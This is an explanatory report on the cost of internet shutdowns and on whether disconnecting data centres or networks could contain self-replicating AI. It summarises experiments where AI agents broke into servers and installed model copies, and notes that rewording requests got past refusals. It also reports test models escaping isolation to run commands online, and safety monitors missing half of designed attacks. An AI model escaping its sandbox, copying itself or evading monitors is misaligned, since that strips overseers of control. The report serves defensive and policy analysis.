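Hanushek estimates that the whole decline in test scores since 2013 will reduce economic growth by a total of about three times America's annual GDP. If the loss is proportional to the fall in scores, the pandemic's share beyond the earlier trend is about one year's GDP. These figures are very uncertain because they cover the rest of the century and assume that test scores will keep affecting growth as they have in the past. The pandemic's share also includes the effects of everything else that disrupted learning in those years,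 such as illness and bereavement, so it does not measure the effect of closures alone.

A Dutch study by Engzell and colleagues measured that effect more directly. It found that primary pupils lost a fifth of a school year during eight weeks of closure, according to *The Impact of COVID-19 in Brazil Through an Educational Neuroscience Lens*. Eight weeks is about a fifth of a school year, so the pupils learned almost nothing from their lessons at home. Those from disadvantaged families lost the most.

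School closures also lowered transmission. *Optimal pandemic control strategies and cost-effectiveness of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions* estimates that they were among the most effective American measures against it but still not worth their cost. Part of the reason is that many American schools stayed closed through the 2020–21 school year, while many European schools reopened without a large increase in infections.

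Travel restrictions caused harm that is even harder to express in money. *Understanding the secondary outcomes of international travel measures during the covid-19 pandemic* (Lee, Zhumatova and colleagues, 2024) found 26 studies of their social effects, which included separated families and lost work. Many seafarers were stuck on their ships for months after their contracts ended. The closure of the US-Canada border kept people from looking after elderly relatives until Canada exempted close family in October 2020, more than six months later. The exemption suggests that governments could have avoided some of the harm with better rules from the start.

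### What shutdowns and outages have cost

Governments have disconnected whole countries from the internet, usually to control information rather than to stop malware. In January 2011, the Egyptian government cut off the country's internet for about five days during mass protests. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated a direct cost of at least $90 million. The full cost was higher, because the estimate included only the revenue that telephone and internet companies lost.

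Shutdowns have since become common. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* counts 212 major ones in 28 countries that year and puts their total cost at $19.7 billion, or about $25 per person affected. Russia accounts for $11.9 billion of this. Russian authorities combined local blackouts with blocks on particular services, and from May onward they often had several in force at once.

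In 2026, the Iranian government imposed a longer national blackout than Egypt's. It lasted from 28 February to 26 May, according to *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026). *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) puts its length at 88 days and reports that access then returned gradually. Iran's communications minister acknowledged that the wartime restrictions had caused direct losses and reduced revenue in the digital economy, according to MTV Lebanon's *وزير الاتصالات الإيرانية*. The admission is credible because a government has little reason to exaggerate the harm done by its own policy.

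Accidents can disconnect people just as thoroughly. On 8 July 2022, a failed upgrade at the Canadian provider Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day. Debit card payments failed across the country, and some people could not reach emergency services. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including computers at airlines and hospitals. On 20 October 2025, a fault in one American region of Amazon's cloud service disrupted thousands of websites and apps for about fifteen hours.

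The table includes estimates by NetBlocks, which monitors internet outages, and by Parametrix and CyberCube, two companies that analyse such risks for insurers.

| Event | Duration | Scope | Estimated loss | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | 5 days | Most of the country | At least $90 million | OECD |
| Rogers, 2022 | About a day | 12 million customers | C$142 million | NetBlocks |
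| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Hours to days | 8.5 million computers | $5.4 billion, large US companies only | Parametrix |
| Amazon cloud, 2025 | 15 hours | Users of one region | $38–581 million, insured losses only | CyberCube |
| Russia, 2025 | Repeated, mostly from May | Regions and services | $11.9 billion | Top10VPN |

These figures are not directly comparable because they cover different losses. The Egyptian figure includes only the losses of telephone and internet companies, and the CrowdStrike figure includes only those of Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft.

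Accidents are also an imperfect guide to what a deliberate cut would cost. A company that disconnects itself can warn its staff, finish urgent work and reconnect when it chooses, whereas technicians had to repair many of the CrowdStrike machines by hand, one at a time. But most accidents leave people with alternatives that a national shutdown would remove. During the Rogers outage, for example, Canadians with another provider could still get online.

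### How researchers estimate the losses

The simplest way to estimate the cost of a shutdown is to multiply a country's GDP per day by the share of the economy that depends on the internet, the share of users who lose access, and the number of days. Top10VPN uses a calculator by NetBlocks that draws on national economic and internet statistics, but has to make further assumptions when access is only partly blocked. In 2025, Russia let through only the first 16 kilobytes of data from many Western websites, which made most of them unusable. Top10VPN treated this as a complete outage of those sites and put the cost at $3.7 billion, almost a third of its total for Russia, but calls the figure a high-level approximation.

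The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes an open internet, instead uses a statistical model of how shutdowns affect GDP, which gives much lower results. It estimates that a day without internet would cost Italy about $5 million, less than 0.1% of the country's daily output. The simple method would give a loss of more than $300 million if 5% of the Italian economy stopped for that day.

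Part of this gap probably exists because people postpone purchases. If an online shop is down for a day and 80% of its customers come back the next day, it loses 20% of a day's sales. An estimate based on daily GDP counts all the sales as lost, so it is too high for short outages.

The same method can underestimate the cost of long outages. Suppose a factory produces goods worth $1 million a day, orders its parts online and keeps enough in stock for five days. An estimator who assumes that a tenth of its output depends on the internet would expect a loss of $100,000 a day.

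| Length of outage | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $300,000 | None |
| 10 days | $1 million | $5 million |

A factory can lose nothing when it is first disconnected and everything later. Estimates that multiply one day's loss by the number of days don't account for this change. The Internet Society, for example, calculates that a week offline would cost Bangladesh seven times as much as a day. Context's *From Iran to Uganda internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) points out that long shutdowns also discourage investment and tourism. These losses may continue after the connection returns.

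Over a longer period, adaptation lowers the daily cost. Maersk's staff returned to paper within days of the NotPetya attack, and a factory could order its parts by telephone if the telephones still worked. Top10VPN stops counting the cost of a social media block after a year because it assumes users have moved to other services by then. The daily cost of an outage may therefore start low, rise as stocks run out, and fall again as people find substitutes.

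Many of the estimates come from organisations with an interest in the result. Top10VPN reviews and recommends VPNs, which help people get around some shutdowns, and it opposes internet censorship. Insurers and the firms that advise them benefit when companies worry about outages. The Internet Society also campaigns against shutdowns but publishes some of the lowest figures, so an estimator's interests do not always determine the estimate, and the choice of method seems to matter more.

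### A break-even rule

Disconnection is worth its cost if

p × L > c × d

where p is the probability that it prevents the damage, L is the loss it would avert, c is the cost of being disconnected for a day, and d is the number of days.

Suppose a worm is spreading on the internet and would cost a company $40 million if it got in, close to what the skin-care company Beiersdorf lost to NotPetya. The company needs two days to install a patch on all its machines. If it stays online, the chance of infection in those two days is 30%. Disconnecting from the internet would prevent two thirds of these infections, but not the ones that arrive on an employee's laptop. So p, the chance that disconnecting prevents an infection, is 20%, and the expected loss averted is $8 million. If being offline costs $2 million a day, two days cost $4 million, so the company should disconnect.

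It should also compare this with a smaller cut. Suppose that blocking the one port the worm uses costs $50,000 a day in lost business, and that it prevents only half of the infections because some partners need an exemption:

| | Block one port | Disconnect completely |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of preventing infection | 15% | 20% |
| Expected loss averted | $6 million | $8 million |
| Cost over two days | $0.1 million | $4 million |
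| Net benefit | $5.9 million | $4 million |

Complete disconnection passes the test, but blocking the port is the better choice. Going from the port block to full disconnection averts another $2 million in losses but costs another $3.9 million. The company should therefore apply the rule to each additional connection it might cut, not only to the plan as a whole. If the worm could attack through many ports, the port block might prevent only a tenth as many infections. Its net benefit would then fall to $0.5 million, and full disconnection would be better.

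The time spent offline matters just as much. If patching takes ten days instead of two, full disconnection costs $20 million. With a 45% chance of infection otherwise, it would save only $18 million on average, even if it prevented every infection. The company can also use the rule to decide when to reconnect. Another day offline costs $2 million, which is 5% of the $40 million an infection would cost, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of infection by at least five percentage points. Once most machines have the patch, an extra day no longer lowers the chance by that much.

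L should include only losses that the cut prevents, not losses it postpones. If the company disconnects for two days and patches nothing, the worm will still be there when the company reconnects.

The hardest number to estimate is p. It depends on how the malware spreads and whether it is already inside, and defenders rarely know either in the first hours. A company can still work out c and L in advance, then calculate how large p has to be to justify disconnecting. In the example, full disconnection for two days breaks even at a p of 10%. The staff on duty then only have to judge whether p is clearly above or below that, which is faster than working out the costs during an outbreak.

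A company that counts only its own losses will probably disconnect too rarely, because it ignores the other companies that its infected machines might attack. Syverson gives the same reason for lockdowns. The customers of NotPetya's large victims lost about four times as much as the victims did. But customers also suffer when a supplier goes offline as a precaution, so a regulator would have to add their losses to both sides of the rule.

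### Why partial cuts cost less than total ones

Authorities can first cut the connections that people need least, and a narrow cut can cost little. To prevent cheating in school exams in 2025, Jordan's authorities blocked only messaging apps, for no more than 90 minutes at a time, through a small number of phone masts near exam centres. The disruption was too small for Top10VPN to include. Exam-related shutdowns in other countries, often lasting only a few hours, cost about $140 million in total, and some cut off millions of people who had nothing to do with the exams. However, the Internet Society cites research that shutdowns do not prevent cheating.

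A partial cut also leaves people with substitutes. Goolsbee and Syverson found that the American stay-at-home orders moved customers from restaurants to grocery shops and from "nonessential" businesses to "essential" ones, while total visits fell only slightly. Households still had to eat, so they spent much of the money elsewhere. An order that closed the grocery shops too would have left them no alternative.

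A total internet shutdown can also disable the alternatives people would turn to. Someone who cannot order online may also be unable to pay by card or call a taxi through an app. Repairs become harder because most companies download their patches. The damage can also spread to other countries. According to the Internet Society, Chad lost its connection when the internet in neighbouring Sudan went down in April 2013, because it had no other route to the rest of the world.

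Closing the last few paths may require cutting off electricity, which is more valuable than the internet. Satellite terminals from Starlink, an American company, do not depend on networks that the Iranian government controls. Digital Impact Lab reports that Mohammad Hafez Hakami, a deputy communications minister, said in September 2026 that if the terminals became widespread, the government would have to cut off the country's electricity in a crisis instead of the internet.

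## Do AI agents need so much computing power that isolating data centres would contain them?

Disconnecting particular buildings is usually less disruptive than disconnecting a whole country. If only large data centres had hardware powerful enough to run a self-replicating AI, defenders could contain it by disconnecting those buildings. This would probably work against the largest models, because each copy needs several expensive servers, but it would not contain models that fit on a single graphics card. In 2026, researchers showed that some of these smaller models can break into poorly protected machines and install themselves there.

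### The case for data centres as a chokepoint

The compute footprint of an AI model is the memory, processors and power that a running copy needs. It depends mainly on the number of parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Some of the most capable models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). Models of that size have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down.

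If an AI needs a lot of computing power, its R is lower even before anyone cuts a connection. Suppose each copy would infect ten other machines on average if any machine could run it. If only one machine in a hundred has the necessary hardware, R falls from 10 to 0.1. Disconnecting the few suitable machines would lower it further.

A model's size also makes it harder to steal. Many developers keep their model weights, the file that contains the parameters, on their own servers, which mostly send out text. Text takes up so little space that a connection of 1 megabit per second can carry answers to about 300 people at once, but the same connection would take three months to send a terabyte of weights. Capping a server's outgoing traffic would therefore greatly slow a theft and hardly affect users. The cap protects less if an intruder controls many servers, since a thousand of them could together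 send the file in about two hours.

### How large is a copy?

The size of the weights in gigabytes is

billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually train models with 16 bits per parameter. Anyone who has the weights can round them to 8 or 4 bits, which makes the file smaller and the model slightly less accurate. The table gives the minimum hardware, assuming data-centre graphics cards with 80 GB of memory each. A running model also needs some memory for the text it is processing.

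| Parameters | Bits each | Size | Minimum hardware | Time to send at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4 | 0.5 GB | Cheap home computer | 40 seconds |
| 27 billion | 4 | 14 GB | One good graphics card | 19 minutes |
| 122 billion | 8 | 122 GB | Two data-centre cards | 2.7 hours |
| 753 billion | 16 | 1.5 TB | Three eight-card servers | 34 hours |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1 TB | Two eight-card servers | 22 hours |
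| 5 trillion | 8 | 5 TB | Eight eight-card servers | 4.6 days |

Real files are usually a little larger than the formula implies, because they keep some of the numbers at higher precision. Willison, a programmer who tests new models on his blog, ran a model with 35 billion parameters from a 20 GB file, compared with the 17.5 GB the formula gives. It produced 103 tokens per second (a token is a short piece of text, a little less than a word) and worked well as an agent over many steps. A model of this size can therefore do useful work outside a data centre.

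The transfer times are less of an obstacle than they look. Data centres often have much faster connections, and at 10 gigabits per second a terabyte takes 13 minutes. A copy of an open-weight model may not have to send its weights, because anyone can download them. In some of the experiments described below, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, without anyone suggesting it, so blocking large transfers between infected machines would not have stopped them.

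### Models that installed themselves on other servers

In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the separate tasks that self-replication requires, such as obtaining computing power and copying weights. The models passed many of the tasks, but the researchers concluded that no model posed a credible threat of self-replication.

A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the non-profit Palisade Research tested the whole process at once. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, they told AI agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working AI model there. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused.

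| Agent's model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Open-weight | 19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Open-weight | 33% |

Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but copied the weights in only eight and got a working model in two. Opus 4.6 copied the weights in 35 of 36 runs and got a working model in 29. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting better at handling very large files and setting up the software to run them, rather than at breaking in. The model's large size had hindered the earlier agents even when the target had the right hardware.

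Counting refusals would have lowered some of these rates considerably. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it succeeded in only 15% of all 82. But Air and colleagues point out that people can remove the safety training from open-weight models, and that rewording the request often got around a refusal.

The Claude and GPT agents could not copy themselves, because their developers do not release the weights. The agents instead installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is about 119 GB of data. The 81% figure therefore measures how often a strong model could set up a weaker one. Any further spread would depend on Qwen, which succeeded 19% of the time against the first target and 6–9% against others.

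The smaller Qwen model did copy itself, spreading from one server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. It exploited a different weakness each time. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was ready to continue.

### Finding a suitable host

A copy can try more than once, so R can reach 1 even if some attempts fail. A copy needs about three attempts to reach an R of 1 if 33% of attempts succeed, and 17 if 6% do. The number of suitable targets it can find matters more than its success rate.

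Air and colleagues made it easy for their agents to find and break into a suitable server. They gave each agent the address of a server with enough computing power, one simple weakness and no active defences. They also stored the login details where real applications rarely keep them. Outside the laboratory, they expect the main obstacle to be finding servers that are powerful enough, reachable and vulnerable. Only a small share of internet servers have suitable graphics cards.

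Suppose a copy survives for ten days, about the median time that companies take to detect an intrusion, and attacks one server an hour. If every server were like Palisade's targets, 240 attempts at a 33% success rate would give an R of 79. If only one server in a thousand were suitable, R would be 0.08. R would reach the threshold of 1 if about one server in 80 were suitable. But the true R could be higher, because a copy could probably rule out most unsuitable servers in seconds and spend its time on the rest.

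In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the experts consulted saw the experiment mainly as a sign of where AI hacking tools are heading, and less as AI escaping human control. That is fair, since the test used planted weaknesses. But hacking tools that spread by themselves would be dangerous even if a person had released them.

### A worm that shares its victims' graphics cards

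The worm built by Guan and colleagues does not need powerful hardware on every machine it infects. It installs its language model on infected machines that have a powerful graphics card, and other infected machines send their queries to one of those. An office computer or a small internet-connected device can therefore host the worm even though it could not run the model itself.

The researchers released the worm 15 times into a test network of 33 machines and let it run for seven days each time. On average, it placed working copies on 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80 GB graphics card. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with such cards, so most copies depended on a model running elsewhere.

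Full attacks succeeded about 37% of the time overall, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research. But several copies could attack the same machine, each with a different plan. If five attempts each had an independent 37% chance, at least one would succeed 90% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since some machines are harder to break into than others, but repetition helps to explain how an unreliable worm reached most of the network.

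The main experiment did not fully test whether the worm could run on stolen computing power. To run several trials in parallel, the researchers ran the worm's AI model entirely on a shared pool of graphics cards. They separately tested whether the worm could install the model on machines with real cards, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). Together, the results suggest that the worm could have sustained itself, but probably more slowly, because a few captured cards might have become a bottleneck.

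The network was also unusually easy to attack. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, the network had no internal barriers, and no security software was set up to stop the worm.

Even under these conditions, the worm needed about five days to reach half the machines, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. NotPetya took seven minutes to infect Maersk's whole network. Defenders who notice an AI worm of this kind on the first day still have time to respond by hand. Faster cards and more efficient models will shorten that time.

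Defenders can also exploit the worm's dependence on a few graphics cards. In the scenario that Guan and colleagues describe, the first copy inside the company relies on a model running on infected machines outside. If the company disconnects before the worm has captured a suitable card inside, the copies there lose access to the model. Once it has captured one, defenders would have to find and cut off every captured card. Copies that lost their model could resume if they later reached another one, so defenders would still need to clean the other infected machines.

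The cards are spread across many sites. Guan and colleagues used two types, both from product classes that have shipped in the millions over four years and are common in cloud services, research clusters and company networks. Air and colleagues say their two smallest models could run on a high-end consumer card, citing a threshold of 40 billion parameters for such hardware from the research group Epoch AI.

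### Can a model spread through television boxes?

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) described in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* how they ran Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, on 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, so they split it between all 15. It ran at 0.39 tokens per second.

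That speed, 0.39 tokens per second, is about 260 times slower than the 103 tokens per second on Willison's computer. If an attack needs 300 answers of 500 tokens each from the model, writing them would take about 24 minutes on Willison's computer and four and a half days at the slower speed. Because one copy of the model occupies 15 boxes, the worm would have to capture 15 more before it could run a second copy. This would take more than two months if it worked out a new attack for each box. It could spread much faster by reusing one successful attack on identical boxes, as an ordinary worm does. Zhou and Freeman expect that a worm running on such devices could have a doubling time of days.

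In a second experiment, the researchers placed an AI worm on one of eight simulated Android devices and told it to spread to the others. Among the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Smaller models managed many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

GLM-5.2 is far too big to run on the devices it spread to. Willison lists it at 753 billion parameters and 1.51 terabytes. Even at 4 bits per parameter, its weights would fill the memory of about 95 television boxes. The model that did run on cheap hardware had not been shown to spread.

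According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics similarly objected that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the experiment did not show self-replication. Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, added that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target devices required no password. Nolan quotes Kurtzer's conclusion that the experiment "was engineered to succeed".

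Because of the missing passwords, the test doesn't show how many real devices the worm could enter. Zhou and Freeman acknowledged that this made their results an upper bound, and that nobody yet has "a full rogue replicator". The instructions to spread matter less, since a criminal who released such a worm would give it the same ones. But because of them, the test provides no evidence that a model would start spreading without being told to.

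Zhou and Freeman forecast that if small models kept improving at their past rate, one with 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2, a model 25 times its size, at this task by the end of 2026. Two other results make this forecast more plausible. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. And when small models left notes for later copies, their success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, without any change to their weights. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warnings about open-weight models because it sells access to closed ones, but the experiments are specific enough for others to check.

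Models that fit on a single cheap device are still unreliable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) describes giving a model with 1 billion parameters control of three household devices. The model followed his three rules, but then reported switching on a garage light that did not exist. A worm that made the same kind of error would waste much of its time on targets that do not exist.

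### Agents that rent computers

An agent with money could buy computing power instead of breaking into computers. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, considered agents that escape human control, earn money and buy computing power to run more copies of themselves. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought such agents might earn substantial sums in existing scam markets and obtain graphics cards through illegitimate channels. It also thought authorities would probably be unable to shut down well-hidden groups of them.

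METR nevertheless gave a specific test for this threat a lower priority than tests of general autonomy and adaptability. AI companies have also given the threat less weight. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release. Some of these changes came before the success rates in Palisade's tests rose, so the changes are weak evidence about the danger today.

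Renting computing power is cheap enough that an AI agent could plausibly pay for its own. A data-centre card that can run a 27-billion-parameter model costs $1–2 an hour, or $24–48 a day. A copy that earned $100 a day could cover its own rent and that of a new copy. The number of copies could then double every day until they ran out of work, victims or cards to rent. If each copy earned less than its rent, the population would shrink unless it had other funds, so an agent's R depends on its earnings as well as its technical skill.

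Rented machines are easier to cut off than stolen ones, because a cloud company can close them all once it links them to the same customer, whereas infected computers may each have a different owner. But it is hard for the company to recognise an agent among its customers. Air and colleagues point out that cloud customers routinely download large models and run AI models on servers, so neither activity is suspicious by itself. Identity checks would help, although an agent could use stolen documents or a human accomplice.

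### Agents that call a hosted model

Most AI agents send each request over the internet to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model in its data centres. The agent on the user's machine is a small program that almost any computer can run. AgentWorm, the attack that passes malicious instructions between agents, needs even less computing power of its own. It only has to deliver some text, because each victim's agent already has access to a model.

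Such an agent can spread to many more machines than one that carries its own weights, but all its copies depend on a company that can refuse their requests. The company could close the accounts they use or look for the same malicious instructions in many customers' requests. This resembles filtering content to stop a conventional worm, with the advantage that every request passes through the company's servers. The company could therefore stop the copies without disconnecting the data centre or its other customers.

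Copies can evade the company hosting their model by using stolen accounts at several providers, or by switching to an open-weight model. Switching is harder to undo. In Palisade's experiment, agents running on Anthropic's hosted model Claude installed the open-weight model Qwen on another server, which took 30 to 60 minutes each time. If Anthropic had then cut off such an agent, Qwen would have kept running. The hosting company may therefore be able to stop an outbreak only before the first successful installation.

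### How the answer depends on the model's size

Cutting off data centres could contain a model with trillions of parameters, because each copy needs several large servers with fast connections between them. The cutoff would have to cover every data centre that could run the model, because copies could run in any data centre left connected if the weights reached it. Operators would also have to verify that systems they believe to be offline really are.

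Isolating only the largest data centres would cut off fewer of the possible hosts for an AI with hundreds of billions of parameters than for a larger one. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes about 377 GB and fits in one eight-GPU server. A university or an ordinary company can own one, so some hosts would remain available. The AI would still find it hard to locate them, and each one would matter more to it.

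Cutting off data centres would not contain models with tens of billions of parameters, because they also run on workstations and good gaming computers. It could still slow their spread. If data centres held 90% of the machines that a model could infect, removing them would lower a reproduction number (R) of 5 to 0.5, but an R of 20 only to 2. Defenders would also have to patch the remaining machines and monitor them for unexpected graphics card use.

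Hardware hardly limits models with a few billion parameters or fewer, so isolating data centres would not help contain them. Their lack of skill limits them at present.

Smaller models are becoming able to replicate. Palisade tested two Qwen models with 35 billion parameters, one generation apart. The older one never produced a working copy in 25 runs, while the newer one did so in four of 31. The 27-billion-parameter model also did better than the one with 122 billion, although the two used different agent software. A cut-off that contains models with a given level of skill this year may therefore fail next year, if smaller models have reached the same level.

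An AI in a data centre could also cause an outbreak without copying any model. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* identifies developing expert-level attack code as the main technical bottleneck for worms that destroy data. If a large model wrote that code for somebody, the worm could be as small as Slammer, and it would keep spreading after the data centre went offline.

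## Would disconnecting networks stop AI that has already spread, and would it be worth the cost?

Small models run on ordinary computers, so copies of a self-replicating AI could spread to many networks before anyone noticed. Disconnecting only the infected networks would probably be worth the disruption, even if it often failed. Shutting down the whole internet could be worth it only against an AI that threatened a catastrophe, and even then it might do more harm than good. Nobody has tried either against a real AI outbreak, so the evidence comes from technical analysis, exercises and smaller incidents.

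### How a global shutdown might work

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about an AI that has escaped human control, spread around the world and become an imminent threat to humanity or the US government. One option is to shut down the internet, which would prevent the AI from installing more copies of itself and existing copies from coordinating.

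The shutdown could target routing. The internet consists of many separately run networks that announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and a few large backbone providers connect the rest. If all the backbone providers withdrew their announcements at once, almost all of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might detect and reverse such a large change.

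The naming system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, is an easier target. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them American and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other servers keep copies of the root information, so most lookups would not fail until about a day after the root servers were shut down. Vermeer also doubts that this would stop a capable AI, because the names exist mainly for people's convenience.

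Physical disconnection would be harder to undo. It would mean cutting undersea cables and shutting down exchange points, the buildings where networks pass traffic to each other. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of cables would disrupt most internet traffic. The remaining traffic could still travel over satellites, private cables and connections within each country.

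A severe slowdown would hinder the AI's transfer of models much more than coordination between its copies. If a connection slowed from 100 megabits per second to 1, sending a 14-gigabyte model would take 31 hours instead of 19 minutes, but a short message between two copies would still arrive in less than a second.

### Why nobody can order one

No government or company controls enough of the internet to shut it down. The US government would need to control foreign backbone providers, or all 12 root server operators, at the same time. Physically disconnecting the internet would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous agreement between countries. A government that controls its national network, as Iran's largely does, can disconnect its own country but not the rest of the world.

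Vermeer concludes that a shutdown would be unreliable, because each method works only under assumptions that are unlikely to hold against a very capable AI. Every method would also leave the existing copies in place, and people would have to organise their removal without the internet.

Vermeer considers two other options. The first is to set off nuclear explosions in space, which could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but buildings would shield much of the equipment. Covering a tenth of the world's land might take 150 explosions, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for an attack. The second is to use specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work, but they are speculative and could also escape control. His paper leaves out local measures such as network segmentation, so its pessimistic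 conclusions don't apply to them.

Even a single building can be hard to cut off against its owner's wishes. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines how US authorities could stop an AI running in an identifiable American data centre. To block every network path, officials would have to reach many private companies, and one missed path could be enough for the AI. The legal powers for this are untested, unsuitable or both. Cutting the electricity would be no easier, since backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic route would be a court order, which takes time.

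### A crisis exercise in which nobody knew who was attacking

In 2025, RAND ran four exercises in which current and former officials, analysts and other participants played the US president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

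The participants first wanted to establish whether China or a rogue AI was responsible, because the right response depended on it. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks. The government could not easily threaten China and seek its help at the same time.

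In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. A week could be a long time to wait, since the AI worm built by Guan and colleagues spread from one host to about 20 in seven days. The participants therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

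They did not know which other systems to disconnect, or whether the government could coordinate a large shutdown. The exercises are useful evidence of what officials would want to know in such a crisis, but they cannot show whether isolating data centres would work, because the organisers scripted the AI's behaviour.

### The smaller shutdowns that AI companies have prepared

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed that closing a connection can fail if the AI keeps running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models in supposedly isolated tests had reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software. OpenAI removed the models' access to this service and finished rebuilding it on 8 July, and cybersecurity tests resumed. The models regained internet access the same day. By 11 July, they were running commands on servers at the model-sharing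 site Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July.

A team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with the service's failure in July did not know how serious it was. OpenAI has since introduced clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a run. Monitoring software scans the models' written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the software should send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. OpenAI eventually wants to fully automate shutdowns for severe problems.

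An hour would be fast enough for a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built, which would grow by about 2% in that time, but too slow for anything like NotPetya, which infected Maersk's network in seven minutes. The monitoring also needs roughly 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Any such procedure depends on detecting the problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed half of the 40 every time. The attacks were specially designed for the test, so the results don't measure how often the monitoring would miss ordinary misbehaviour.

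Axios also describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can stop a single request, an agent or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials agents use. Such a narrow shutdown causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. But it works only where the company controls access, so it cannot stop a copy running independently on somebody else's computer.

### How much time would a cut buy?

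Growth from one host to about 20 in seven days means an average doubling time of about 1.6 days. If a similar worm were spreading between networks and a cut stopped 90% of that spread, the worm would reach uninfected networks about five days later. That might be enough time to install existing patches, but probably not to replace outdated systems.

The five-day delay is only an illustration, because the test network was small and unusually easy to attack. The worm also spread faster at first, then slowed as it ran out of easy targets. It reached half the machines in about five days, which corresponds to a doubling time of 1.2 days and a delay of only four days. It could spread much more slowly on real networks, which have fewer weaknesses and fewer graphics cards for it to use. Nobody has measured how fast such a worm would spread from one company to another.

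The worm would also keep spreading inside infected networks. With a 90% cut, the number of newly infected networks would fall over time only if each infected network would otherwise have infected fewer than ten others.

Any copies that defenders had not removed would still be there after reconnection. Suppose 10,000 machines are infected, disconnecting the network stops all spread for a week, and defenders clean 90% of the machines in that time. If the worm then spreads as before, the remaining 1,000 infections grow back to 10,000 in about five days, so the week offline delays the outbreak by about twelve days in total.

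The time offline is valuable mainly if defenders use it to make it harder for the worm to spread after reconnection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that segmentation, patching, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen credentials would all still block this worm's routes.

### What the AI would lose, and what defenders would lose

Besides keeping an AI from reaching new hosts, a cut between networks would stop copies on opposite sides from working together. In the tests by Guan and colleagues, copies shared stolen passwords and agreed on targets so that two of them would not attack the same machine. Copies separated by a cut could not coordinate like this or share graphics cards. The cut would also stop the AI from sending stolen data out or paying for rented computers.

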